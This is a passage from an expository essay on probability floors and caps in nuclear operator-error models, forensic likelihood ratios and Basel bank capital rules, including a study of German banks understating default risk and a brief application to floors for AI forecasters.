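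EPRI suggested this in 2010 for cases in which several modelled errors belong to the same safety function. It also warned that floors on individual errors can make the result depend on how finely an analyst divides a task. For example, one analyst might treat the failure to start emergency cooling as a single error, while another counts failing to open the right procedure and failing to carry it out as two errors. If each error gets its own minimum, the second analyst's total is twice as high for the same task.

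### Known and unknown shared causes

EPRI's newest method, published in its final form in 2025, uses this approach throughout the model. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*. The method divides the risk of operator error into three parts. The first is the chance that the crew fails at one action independently of the others. The second is a known cause that could make a group of actions fail, such as misunderstanding what the plant needs. The third is a single event that represents dependence nobody has analysed. This event replaces the floor, and analysts attach it to almost all the operator actions that follow an initial event.

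The older approach searches the cut sets for combinations of operator errors, which can number in the tens of thousands. In the new method, analysts start with what the operators are trying to achieve. They group actions that share a goal or support the same system, then write a short account of how one cause could make them all fail. If they can't explain why the actions belong together, they change the groups. Unlike a minimum probability alone, the explanation can also suggest a remedy, such as better training or a clearer procedure.

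Thornsbury and colleagues work through an example about the seals on the pumps that circulate a reactor's cooling water. If the seals lose their own cooling, they can leak. Seven operator actions help protect them, including stopping the pumps and starting a backup supply of cooling water. The crew has 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the action.

The analysts first used EPRI's standard checklist to look for a shared cause of failure. They asked whether the crew might miss the relevant information, misread it, skip a step or misunderstand an instruction. They calculated a negligible probability of a shared failure because several alarms would alert the crew to the problem and the actions had no single procedural step in common.

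Instead of accepting that result, they considered the possibility that the crew would concentrate on the wrong problem, a cause the checklist leaves out. Thornsbury and colleagues note that this happened during a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant, where the operators overlooked cooling of the pump seals. Under the method, the recommended probability for this cause is 1 in 2,000 if the crew has less than an hour and 1 in 20,000 if it has longer.

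In this example, the shared cause raises the estimated risk far more than a conventional floor would. The two least likely errors in the group have probabilities of 5.7 and 9.3 in 10,000. If they were independent, both would happen about once in 1.9 million cases. A floor would raise this to 1 in 100,000, but the analysts estimate that the shared cause raises it to 1 in 2,000. If they are right, a floor alone would understate the risk by a factor of 50.

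That estimate is much less well supported than the detailed reasoning suggests. The method starts with the 1 in 100,000 minimum from EPRI's 2010 report, multiplies it by five because of the large uncertainty, and multiplies it by ten when there is too little time for extra staff to help, which gives 1 in 2,000. The cause is now explicit, but its probability still comes from a number that EPRI admitted was a judgment. The recommended value also acts much like a floor because analysts use it when the standard calculation gives a negligible result.

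Another way to estimate the shared cause is to take the smallest probability, among the seven actions, that the crew fails to recognise what it should do. This gives about 1 in 7,000. Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology*, choose the higher value of 1 in 2,000. They compare it with the older rules, which give between about 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 59, depending on which errors occur together. The new value is near the bottom of that range, so plants that adopt the method may report lower risks for some combinations.

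According to Gunter and colleagues, the new method shortens calculations and removes a fault in some existing models, where taking a safety system out of service lowers the calculated risk. Grouping the unknown causes into one event also makes the important contributors easier to see.

The single event leaves some problems with floors unsolved. Using it means assuming that an unknown cause would make every action it is attached to fail, however much time separates them. An accident with five opportunities for recovery therefore gets the same allowance as one with two. Someone also still has to choose the event's probability. A minimum for combined errors was first a suggestion with exceptions, but the 2024 edition of the US standard for these models requires analysts to define one.

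Thornsbury and colleagues report that peer reviewers who examined the method in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws. The reviewers asked for more documentation of its technical basis, especially of how analysts identify the groups of related actions, and for more testing on earthquakes and other external hazards. Their review produced 11 findings. EPRI's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, a register of new techniques, shows that work to resolve them is still under way. It also lists another method, from 2025, that builds dependence between errors into the model. Two utilities are testing EPRI's method this year, and reviews of the trials are planned for 2027.

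## Caps on the strength of forensic evidence

Forensic scientists can test their methods on thousands of cases with known answers, which analysts of nuclear accidents mostly can't do. Some use the results to limit how strong a conclusion their software may report. British DNA laboratories instead use a round number, one in a billion, as the limit.

The quantity they limit is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a competing hypothesis is true:

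LR = P(evidence | H₁) / P(evidence | H₂).

Suppose a bloodstain has a DNA profile that one person in a million shares, and a suspect has that profile. A match is certain if the suspect left the blood and has a one in a million chance if an unrelated person did, so the likelihood ratio is a million. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the suspect left the blood are then a million times the prior odds. Vergeer (2026) points out in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* that the expert supplies the ratio, while the judge or jury supplies the prior odds from the rest of the case.

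A cap on the likelihood ratio doesn't cap the final probability. If an expert isn't allowed to report a ratio above 100, a jury that starts at even odds can reach 99%, while a jury that starts at one in 10,000 can reach only about 1%.

### Ratios that no test could check

A DNA profile records which variants a person has at about 16 places in the genome, called markers. Software estimates how common each variant is and multiplies the results across markers. Fifteen markers that each match one person in seven would give a ratio of nearly five trillion.

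The databases behind these figures are small. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Allele frequency databases and reporting guidance* (2024) lists 2,550 copies of each marker (1,275 people) for the white British population and 110 copies (55 people) for the Middle Eastern and North African group. Pairing everyone in the larger database with everyone else gives only about 812,000 comparisons, so a ratio in the trillions depends on the assumption that markers vary independently. Geneticists can check that assumption for any two markers, but not for whole profiles at that level of rarity.

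Voice comparison has less theory behind it. Software scores how well two recordings match, with newer systems using neural networks. The score isn't a probability, so a second model has to convert it into a likelihood ratio. A common method fits one bell curve to scores from pairs of recordings by the same speaker and another to scores from pairs by different speakers. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at the new score divided by the height of the second. Far from the centre of a curve, where there are few or no test scores, the ratio depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

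Morrison and Poh (2018), in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, describe a real case about which of two sisters had spoken in a phone recording. The analysts had five recordings of each sister. Bell curves fitted to these ten recordings gave a ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁸ in favour of the younger sister. For one recording known to be of the elder sister, the ratio was 3 × 10⁴⁰. The ratios favoured the correct sister wherever the answer was known, but ten recordings are too few to show that something happens once in 10⁴⁰ times.

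### The one-in-a-billion cap

British laboratories cap the likelihood ratio they report for a full DNA match at about a billion, even when the calculated figure is far higher. According to *The Problem of Probabilistic Genotyping*, an opinion page from the forensic consultancy The Forensic Institute, the cap was introduced to ensure confidence in the calculations, and the United States did not adopt it.

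The Regulator's guidance, last updated in July 2024, keeps the cap of a billion but doesn't derive that figure. It relies on *Consideration of the probative value of single donor 15-plex STR profiles* (Hopwood, Puch-Solis and colleagues, 2012), which found that even the most common full profiles have ratios of about a trillion in three British populations. The cap therefore makes a full match look at least 1,000 times weaker than the calculated ratio would. It also saves laboratories from calculating a ratio they already know exceeds a billion.

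This shortcut makes the cap a default value, which can be too high. For an older set of markers, the most common profile in the East and South East Asian group has a ratio of only 550 to 663 million. Reporting a billion would overstate the evidence by up to 80%, so the Regulator now tells laboratories to calculate the ratio for that group. They must also calculate it if the alternative suspect is a sibling, parent or child, who shares much more DNA than a stranger. For more distant relatives, a full 16-marker profile still gives a ratio of about a billion.

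The figures for relatives needed correcting. Two of the markers lie close together on chromosome 12, and Bright and colleagues (2013) showed that Hopwood and colleagues had misread earlier work on how to allow for this. Experts can make mistakes in these calculations, which is an argument against quoting the results at face value.

But one in a billion is much too small to cover ordinary human error. Suppose a laboratory mixes up or contaminates samples in a way that produces a false match once in 100,000 cases. The chance of a reported match with an innocent person is then at least one in 100,000, so the likelihood ratio for the reported match can't exceed about 100,000. It makes little difference whether the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues made the same argument about risk reports, and it implies that a court should consider laboratory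 error separately rather than rely on the cap.

DNA analysts also build caution into the calculation itself. They adjust for the limited size of the databases and for the greater chance that people with shared ancestry share variants. In more than 99.9% of cases in one simulation the Regulator cites, the recommended adjustment for ancestry gave a lower ratio than the unadjusted calculation for any other population group.

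For forensic evidence in general, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026) bases the precision of a reported ratio on the quality of the data. An expert with a large, relevant data set should report the ratio to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10. An expert with limited data should give only a range, such as "between ten and one hundred", and one who relies on experience alone should use words instead of numbers. The guidance also says that a single observation is unlikely to justify a ratio above 1,000 without a good data set. That figure is a judgment, like the minimums for operator error in nuclear models, but an expert can exceed it by collecting better data.

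### Deriving a limit from test results

In 2016, Vergeer and four colleagues proposed calculating the limits instead of choosing them. Their method, called empirical lower and upper bounds, finds how high a ratio can go before one more mistake would make using the system worse than not using it.

To see how it works, imagine someone who will treat two recordings as the same speaker only if the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold t, which is above 1. This is the right policy if, after allowing for the prior odds, a false match matters t times as much as a missed match. Let M be the share of same-speaker pairs that fail to exceed the threshold and F the share of different-speaker pairs that exceed it. The person's expected loss, in units where missing every match costs 1, is

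M + t · F.

A system that always reports a neutral likelihood ratio of 1 never exceeds the threshold t. It misses every match and makes no false ones, so its miss rate M is 1, its false match rate F is 0, and its loss, M + tF, is 1. The real system is worth using at that threshold only if its loss is below 1.

A system with no false matches in its tests would pass at any threshold, however high, because F would be zero. The method therefore adds one imaginary misleading result to each group. If m of the nₛ same-speaker pairs really fell short and k of the n_d different-speaker pairs really exceeded the threshold, the condition becomes

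(m + 1)/(nₛ + 1) + t · (k + 1)/(n_d + 1) < 1.

The upper limit is the highest t that satisfies this, and the software replaces any larger ratio with the limit. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning for thresholds below 1, where a neutral system would accept every pair and have a loss of t.

If there are n pairs of each kind and the system separates them perfectly, the condition simplifies to t < n. With k real false matches, the limit falls to n/(k + 1), provided that all the same-speaker pairs still exceed it.

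| Test pairs of each kind | Upper limit with no false matches | With one false match | With nine false matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

In the sisters' case, with five recordings each and perfect separation, the ratio is limited to between 1/5 and 5. To justify a ratio of a billion in this way, a laboratory would have to compare different people a billion times without a false match.

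The choice of one imaginary mistake is a convention. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror* module, which calculates the bounds, adds one to each side by default but lets the user choose another number. Adding two would halve the limit for a perfect record, and adding three would cut it to n/3, the same limit given by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

Counting comparisons can make a test look larger than it is. With two recordings from each of ten speakers, comparing each speaker's first recording with all ten second recordings gives 10 same-speaker pairs and 90 different-speaker pairs. If the system separates them perfectly, the formula allows ratios up to 83 but no lower than about 1/11. But the 90 pairs reuse the same 20 recordings, so one speaker with a very ordinary voice could cause many false matches.

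### Shrinking every ratio

Morrison and Poh object that, with the bounds, a better match raises the ratio only up to the limit, so a match that barely reaches the limit gets the same ratio as an outstanding one. Instead, they propose shrinking all the ratios toward 1 by an amount that depends on how much data there is.

Their method starts with logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio:

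ln LR = a + b · score.

This method is Platt scaling applied to a match score. At every score in the test data, the method adds two imaginary results, one from the same speaker and one from different speakers. Each pair is evidence that the score doesn't distinguish same from different speakers, so together the pairs flatten the fitted line and pull every likelihood ratio toward 1. The imaginary results have a fixed total weight, equal to five real ones, so they change the ratios a lot when there are ten real results but very little when there are 1,000.

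| Method | Ratio for the younger sister, disputed recording | Highest ratio for a known recording of the elder sister |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curves, no limit | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Wider curves that allow for the small sample | 2,439 | 4,876 |
| Empirical bounds | 5 | 5 |
| Shrinking | 4.6 | 9.6 |

Starting from even odds, either of the last two methods gives a probability of 82% or 83%, while the wider curves give more than 99.9%. The recordings of the two sisters were far apart on the scale, but that gap has little effect on the result under either of the cautious methods. Morrison and Poh defend this because, with so few recordings, nobody can tell whether a wide gap comes from the voices or from chance.

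They also tested the methods on larger collections of voices, faces and glass fragments, and scored the results with the log-likelihood-ratio cost. This is the average log penalty, in bits, for someone who starts at 50% and updates on each likelihood ratio, with same-source and different-source pairs weighted equally. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 means the system is uninformative, according to *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (2024).

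| Test data | Bell curves | Bell curves with empirical bounds | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with shrinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voices, first system | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.413 | 0.430 |
| Voices, second system | 0.357 | 0.361 | 0.261 | 0.290 |
| Faces, first system | 0.220 | 0.206 | 0.169 | 0.181 |
| Faces, neural network | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
| Glass | 0.391 | 0.389 | 0.021 | 0.104 |

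The bounds hardly changed the scores for voices and glass. They helped with faces, where the scores did not follow bell curves and the fitted curves produced some extremely large ratios. But switching to logistic regression helped more than the bounds did on every set except the first, which was also the only one where the scores fitted the bell curves well.

Shrinking made logistic regression worse in every test, and on the glass data the log-likelihood-ratio cost rose fivefold. Morrison and Poh concluded that they had probably shrunk too much. They did not rerun the tests with less shrinking, because they advise against changing the amount after seeing the results.

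These tests don't fairly assess either method, because both are meant to prevent overstatement when data is scarce, and even the smallest collection had 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs. Morrison and Poh did simulate small samples, drawing ten scores of each kind 1,000 times. The bounds were usually the least accurate, and the shrunken ratios were almost always weaker than the true ones. However, the simulated scores followed perfect bell curves, which favours methods that assume them. The accuracy measure also treats overstatement and understatement alike, whereas a court may prefer somewhat understated evidence to overstated evidence.

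### Limits for deepfakes and faces

Forensic software now includes these limits as standard tools. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's toolkit, rebuilt in 2025, offers the empirical bounds and, in its `lir.algorithms.invariance_bounds` module, a newer method by Alberink and colleagues.

*A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* (Guo, Li and Tang, 2026) applied the bounds to a neural network that detects faked images of faces. The bounds limited the likelihood ratios to between 1/231 and 98, where a high ratio means the image is probably fake.

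Mistakes probably limited the ratio more than a shortage of data did. The researchers set aside 6,367 frames from 199 real videos to fit the ratios, and with no mistakes on those frames, the limit could have been about 6,400. But each video supplied about 32 frames. If each video counted only once, the limit could have been only about 199, even with no mistakes.

The limits also hold only for images like those in the tests. Given one real and one fake image from the original collection, the detector gave the fake a higher score 98% of the time. On five other collections, this fell to between 62% and 78%, where guessing would give 50%. A ratio of 98 would very likely be far too high for those images, and the calculation of the bounds would not show the error.

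Human experts also tend to claim more than their test results support. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* uses examiners' answers in European proficiency tests to calculate a likelihood ratio for each pair of photographs, which measures how strongly the pair supported a match. The ratios for photographs of the same person never exceeded 50. For a typical pair that supported a match, 75% of examiners chose wording that implied a higher ratio than the calculated one.

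### Valid evidence lost

The main objection to a cap is that it throws away evidence. Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a DNA database and have no other evidence, so the prior odds are about one to 60 million. A likelihood ratio of a trillion raises the odds to about 17,000 to one. With the ratio capped at a billion, the odds are about 17 to one, a probability of 94%. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to 1,000 people, the capped odds would be about a million to one, and the cap would make no practical difference.

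*A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) argues that the likelihood ratio is the most informative summary of the evidence, and that experts should present it to the court and explain how they obtained it. This works well for DNA, where an expert can explain the genetics. It is less convincing for the sisters' recordings, because an honest expert would have to say that the figure of 2 × 10¹⁸ came from the shape of a curve.

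A likelihood ratio can still be useful when some information is lost. Vergeer's 2026 paper compares several kinds of likelihood-ratio systems, some of which discard much of what the instruments measure, and shows that all of them improve on the prior odds under proper scoring rules as long as they are calibrated. His result doesn't exactly cover capped ratios, which deliberately understate the strength of some evidence, but the bounds similarly test whether the system still beats a neutral answer.

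Another objection is that a round number such as a billion has no statistical basis. Its defenders can reply that it is simple, that every laboratory can apply it in the same way, and that it errs in the defendant's favour for most full profiles. Empirical bounds have a better basis, but someone still has to choose how many imaginary mistakes to add. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) make a related complaint about a clause on impossibility in an international standard. They argue that declaring something impossible goes beyond the evidence and takes a decision away from the court. A cap is more modest than a claim of impossibility, but setting one also involves judging which errors matter most.

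### A floor based on a forecaster's record

The reasoning behind empirical bounds can produce a floor for an AI forecaster. Resolved questions serve as the test pairs, with events that happened in one group and events that didn't in the other. The likelihood ratio is the odds the AI gave, divided by the odds implied by the base rate. Putting this into the formula for the lower limit gives a simple approximation, as long as the record includes a reasonable number of events that happened:

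floor ≈ (failures + 1) / (number of events forecast at or below the floor that did not happen).

Here a failure is an event that happened despite a forecast at or below the floor. An AI whose 100 lowest forecasts were all for events that didn't happen would get a floor of about 1%, and one with 1,000 such forecasts would get 0.1%. One failure would double either floor. By this standard, Mantic's 5% floor would suit a record of about 20 very low forecasts without a failure. The floor falls as the record grows, as it does with Laplace smoothing, so a developer wouldn't have to keep justifying the same number.

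It is hard to find a track record that applies to a general forecasting system. *From data to a validated score-based LR system* (Leegwater, Vergeer and colleagues, 2024) recommends automated likelihood ratios for a steady flow of cases that involve essentially the same question and method of analysis. Glass fragment cases meet that condition. A general forecasting system may get a question about an election, then one about a film's opening weekend, and its developers may replace the underlying model within months. The deepfake detector lost much of its accuracy when it was applied to other collections of faces, and switching from questions about sports to questions about wars is presumably a larger change.

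Forecasters also lack a court's reason to err in one direction. Criminal courts generally consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, so weakening the evidence against a defendant is the cautious choice. People who use a forecast act at different probabilities, so raising the forecast is not cautious for all of them.

Frequently repeated questions, such as those on ForecastBench about chess ratings, most resemble a forensic laboratory's flow of cases. For these questions, a developer could limit the likelihood ratio, as forensic software does, instead of the probability. If the AI's evidence can change the odds by at most a factor of ten, the AI can forecast anything from 0.1% to 9% on a question with a 1% base rate, and anything from 9% to 91% on a question with a 50% base rate. A fixed 1% floor would prevent the AI from going below the base rate on the first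 question, but let it go as low as 1% on the second.

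## Minimum default probabilities in bank capital rules

Some banks use their own models to estimate how likely their borrowers are to default. These banks gain from low estimates, which reduce the capital they must hold, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Regulators set a floor, or minimum, for the estimates, but in a large study of German banks that understated risk, the floor was far too low to correct their estimates.

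### From a default probability to a capital requirement

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international capital rules that national regulators then adopt. Its Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, let banks replace fixed capital charges with charges that depend on the risk of each loan. The committee's *IRB approach* chapter on risk weights ("IRB" means "internal ratings-based") gives the formula for these charges. The formula's main inputs are the probability that the borrower defaults within a year (PD), the share of the loan that the bank would then lose (LGD), the size of the loan and its maturity.

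For a loan to a large company with a maturity of 2.5 years, the capital requirement as a share of the loan is

K = LGD · [N((G(PD) + √R · G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] / (1 − 1.5b),

where R = 0.12 + 0.12 · e^(−50·PD) and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 · ln PD)².

N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and G is its inverse. The term with N estimates the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in 1,000 would be worse. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together. The formula subtracts PD because banks cover expected losses separately. The divisor raises the charge to allow for a borrower's credit getting worse before the loan matures.

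A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts by comparing them with outcomes, but the capital formula uses a bank's forecast without checking it against the outcome. Banks must check their models against actual defaults every year, but a bank may have no defaults among its very safe borrowers to check against.

### Two kinds of floor

Basel II set a minimum default probability of 0.03% for loans to companies and banks. The final Basel III rules, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, raise it to 0.05%. The Committee's *IRB approach* chapter on inputs also applies the 0.05% minimum to most retail loans, but sets 0.1% for credit-card and similar borrowers who carry a balance. Loans to governments have no minimum.

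The floor in 2026 depends on the country. The EU has used the new rules since January 2025. The UK still has a single floor of 0.03%, according to OpenAfterHours, which documents software for calculating bank capital. OpenAfterHours' *Quick Reference* gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the new UK rules.

These minimums are input floors, because they limit a number that goes into the formula. Basel III also has an output floor, which limits the result for the whole bank. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard fixed weights would give. The EU is phasing this floor in, and it is 55% for 2026.

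The output floor can have a much larger effect. An unrated company usually has a standard weight of 100%, while the formula with a PD of 0.05% gives a weight of about 17%. If a bank lent only to such companies, the full output floor would roughly quadruple its capital requirement. The floor might not raise the requirement for a bank with enough riskier loans. Once the floor does determine a bank's total requirement, small changes in the bank's default estimates no longer affect that total, whether the borrowers are safe or risky.

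### One loan with and without the floor

Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a large company whose true default probability is 0.01%. The loan is unsecured, ranks ahead of the company's subordinated debt and matures in 2.5 years. The final Basel rules set the LGD for this loan at 40% under the simpler version of the approach, in which the bank estimates only the PD. The calculation leaves out the extra buffers banks must hold and assumes the output floor has no effect.

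At a default probability of 0.01%, the formula gives a bad-year default rate of 0.57%, and the maturity adjustment multiplies the capital requirement by 2.39. The requirement is therefore 0.4 × (0.57% − 0.01%) × 2.39, or about 0.54% of the loan. At 0.05%, the bad-year rate is 2.04% and the maturity adjustment is 1.75, which gives a requirement of 1.40%.

| True default probability | Capital without a floor | With a 0.03% floor | With a 0.05% floor |
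| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | €54,000 | €103,000 | €140,000 |
| 0.03% | €103,000 | €103,000 | €140,000 |
| 0.05% | €140,000 | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| 0.10% | €211,000 | €211,000 | €211,000 |

The 0.05% floor multiplies the safest borrower's PD by five and the required capital by 2.6. It also makes the bank hold the same capital for each of the first three borrowers, even though one is five times as likely to default as another.

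The bank still has some reason to prefer the safest borrower, because the expected loss is €400 a year at a PD of 0.01% and €2,000 at 0.05%, a difference of €1,600. If shareholders' money costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, then without a floor the €86,000 difference in capital would save it another €8,600 a year on the safer loan. The floor therefore removes about 84% of the bank's financial reason to choose the safer borrower at the same interest rate, and the same share of the reward for building a model that can tell the two apart.

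But the floor also removes the incentive to report a borrower's default probability as 0.01% when it is really 0.05%. This incentive is strongest at the lowest probabilities, because required capital rises most steeply there. Cutting an estimate from 0.05% to 0.01% saves about nine times as much capital as cutting one from 1.04% to 1.00%.

The formula also needs a floor for a mathematical reason. At a PD of about 0.0003%, the maturity adjustment involves dividing by zero. A floor of 0.001% would prevent that, so there must be other reasons for choosing 0.05%.

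### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened when Germany introduced Basel II. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted the model-based approach. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, a bank's capital requirement depended on its PD estimates for some loans but not for others, and the bank reported estimates for both groups.

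The researchers compared the estimates with defaults over the following year, using corporate loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. For loans under the standard approach, the estimates averaged 2.6%, and 2.2% of the loans defaulted. For model-based loans, the estimates averaged 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted. The recession probably doesn't explain the difference, because it affected both groups and the estimates for model-based loans were too low in all five years.

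The researchers also looked at companies that had both kinds of loan in the same year, usually from different banks. A German company that defaults on one loan generally defaults on all of them, so the banks were estimating the same probability. Their estimates were 22% to 29% lower for the loans where the estimate affected capital.

Banks with lower capital ratios, which had more to gain from low estimates, reported lower default probabilities. For the same company in the same year, a bank's estimate was about 2% higher for each additional percentage point in its capital ratio. Banks also understated the probabilities most for the safest borrowers, where doing so saved the most capital.

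| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, from estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults | Total shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 | €1.2 billion |

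Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Some of the ninefold gap in the safest group would probably have appeared even if every bank had been honest, because sorting loans by their estimates puts the borrowers whose risk was most badly underestimated into the lowest group. The comparison within companies avoids this problem and suggests that incentives had a smaller effect. Among companies with below-median PDs, estimates were about 30% lower when they affected capital. Reversing a 30% cut would raise the safest group's average estimate from 0.06% to about 0.09%, still far below the actual default rate of 0.53%. Ordinary model error may therefore explain more of the gap than strategic understatement, unless banks also understated the risk of these companies when capital wasn't at stake.

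### What the interest rates imply

Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. Interest rates averaged 8.8% on model-based loans and 7.9% on the others. For the same company in the same year, the rate was about one percentage point higher on the model-based loan, or two points after also adjusting for differences between banks in each year.

Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk and left it out of their reports. The evidence for this is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence on defaults. The researchers had to infer interest rates from loan balances and companies' total interest payments, and the comparison within companies uses only 1,677 observations. A higher rate on one of two loans to the same company also can't mean that the company was more likely to default on that loan. It could reflect different terms or a bank with more bargaining power.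 The rates do show that the banks weren't offering cheaper loans to match their low risk estimates.

When a loan moved to the model-based approach, its estimated default probability did not change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered the numbers on existing loans. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions of a borrower out of the model, which supervisors would struggle to detect.

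The recorded estimates could also be too low without any bank deliberately understating risk. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank will tend to make the loan, and only its estimate will enter the records. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates are evidence against this being the whole explanation, but they can't rule it out as part of the explanation. The same thing could happen if a company asked several AI systems to rate the risk of a project and submitted the lowest figure.

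### How much a floor could have corrected

The 0.03% floor was already in force during the study. Raising it to 0.05% could have increased any estimate by at most 0.02 percentage points, or about 4% of the 0.47-point gap in the safest group. It would have changed nothing in the other three groups.

The effect on capital would have been somewhat larger, because required capital rises steeply with default probability near zero. Even if every loan in the safest group had been at the old floor, the new floor would have added only about €2.4 billion, or 7% of the total shortfall. The true figure must be lower, since the group's average estimated default probability was already 0.06%.

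A floor of 0.53% would have brought the safest group's estimates up to its actual default rate. But half of the loans had estimates below 0.39%, so more than half would have had the same PD. Banks would have lost most of the reward for distinguishing among those loans, and the purpose of the reform was to provide that reward.

The Basel floor therefore helps against extreme claims, such as a default probability of one in 100,000, but it does little about an estimate of 0.1% that should be 0.5%. The output floor can recover more capital because it works regardless of which estimates are too low or by how much.

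### Lending to the safest borrowers

Capital requirements affect how much banks lend. Behn and colleagues found that banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and that the increase was larger for companies with low default probabilities. At the adopting banks, model-based loans needed roughly one percentage point less capital than other loans, and lending on them grew about 8% more.

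These figures allow a rough estimate of the floor's effect, which the study did not measure. For a borrower with a true PD of 0.01%, raising the floor from 0.03% to 0.05% adds 0.37 points of capital. If lending responds in proportion, banks would lend such borrowers about 3% less. Compared with no floor, the 0.05% floor adds 0.86 points, which implies about 7% less lending.

These estimates assume that the safest borrowers respond like the average borrower in the study. Large, safe companies can often issue bonds instead, so their total borrowing might fall by less. The harm from reduced lending also depends on whether the banks are right about who is safe. The German companies with the lowest estimated default probabilities defaulted about once in 190 loan-years, so lending less to some of them may have done little harm.

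### An upper limit from the default record

A bank with no defaults in its records can't estimate a PD by dividing defaults by loans, because the answer would be zero. Pluto and Tasche (2004), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, propose using the highest probability that is still reasonably compatible with the record. If n borrowers have had no defaults and their risks are independent, the upper limit at confidence level γ is

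1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, this is the rule of three from the first section. The method also uses the bank's ranking of its borrowers. Suppose there are 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in the riskier grade B and 300 in the riskiest, grade C, and none has defaulted in a year. Grade A can't be riskier than the other two, so the most cautious assumption for A is that all three are equally risky. The estimate for A can then use all 800 borrowers. The estimate for B uses the 700 in B and C, and the estimate for C uses only the 300 in C.

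| Confidence level | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C | Grade A if defaults are correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.15% |
| 75% | 0.17% | 0.20% | 0.46% | 0.40% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.76% | 0.86% |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 0.98% | 2.28% | 5.29% |

The last column allows for the possibility that one good year for the economy protected all the borrowers at once. After five years without a default, the 90% limit for grade A with correlation falls from 0.86% to 0.11%.

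This limit falls as the record grows, like the limits that forensic scientists derive from test results. A bank would need about 4,600 independent borrowers without a default to report 0.05% at 90% confidence, and about 23,000 to report 0.01%. A bank with a long record without defaults could therefore go below the Basel floor, while one with 50 borrowers would have to stay far above it.

The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the confidence level. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels but leave the exact choice open. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) reports that British rules once required banks to use such an upper limit and let each bank set its own level. With one default among 1,000 independent borrowers, the limit is 0.47% at 95% confidence and 0.17% at 50%, so a bank could cut its estimate by nearly two thirds on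 the same data by choosing the lower level.

Tasche proposes a Bayesian estimate that avoids this choice. It treats all default probabilities as equally likely at first, then updates on the default record. In the simplest case, its average matches the Laplace smoothing estimate. One default among 1,000 borrowers gives 0.20%, which is between the limits at 50% and 75% confidence.

The upper limit can also discourage good modelling. If the bank in the example merged its three grades into one, all 800 borrowers would get the 90% limit of 0.29%, whereas the average limit with separate grades is 0.49%. A bank that wants low estimates therefore gains by not separating riskier borrowers from safer ones, unless its supervisor objects.

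The method can be very cautious if even a few borrowers default. With two defaults in grade B and one in grade C, grade A's 90% limit rises to 0.83%, although no borrower in A defaulted and the whole portfolio's default rate was 0.375%. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the estimates down in such cases. They also advise against using the method for one safe grade in a portfolio that otherwise has plenty of defaults, so it would not have suited most of the German corporate loans.

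Supervisors had the simpler option there of combining the banks' records. Each bank averaged about 260 loans a year in the safest group. If defaults are independent, a bank with that many loans and a true default rate of 0.53% has a 25% chance of seeing no defaults in a year, so its own record could easily look fine. Across the 45 banks and five years, the estimates for that group implied about 36 defaults, but about 315 occurred.
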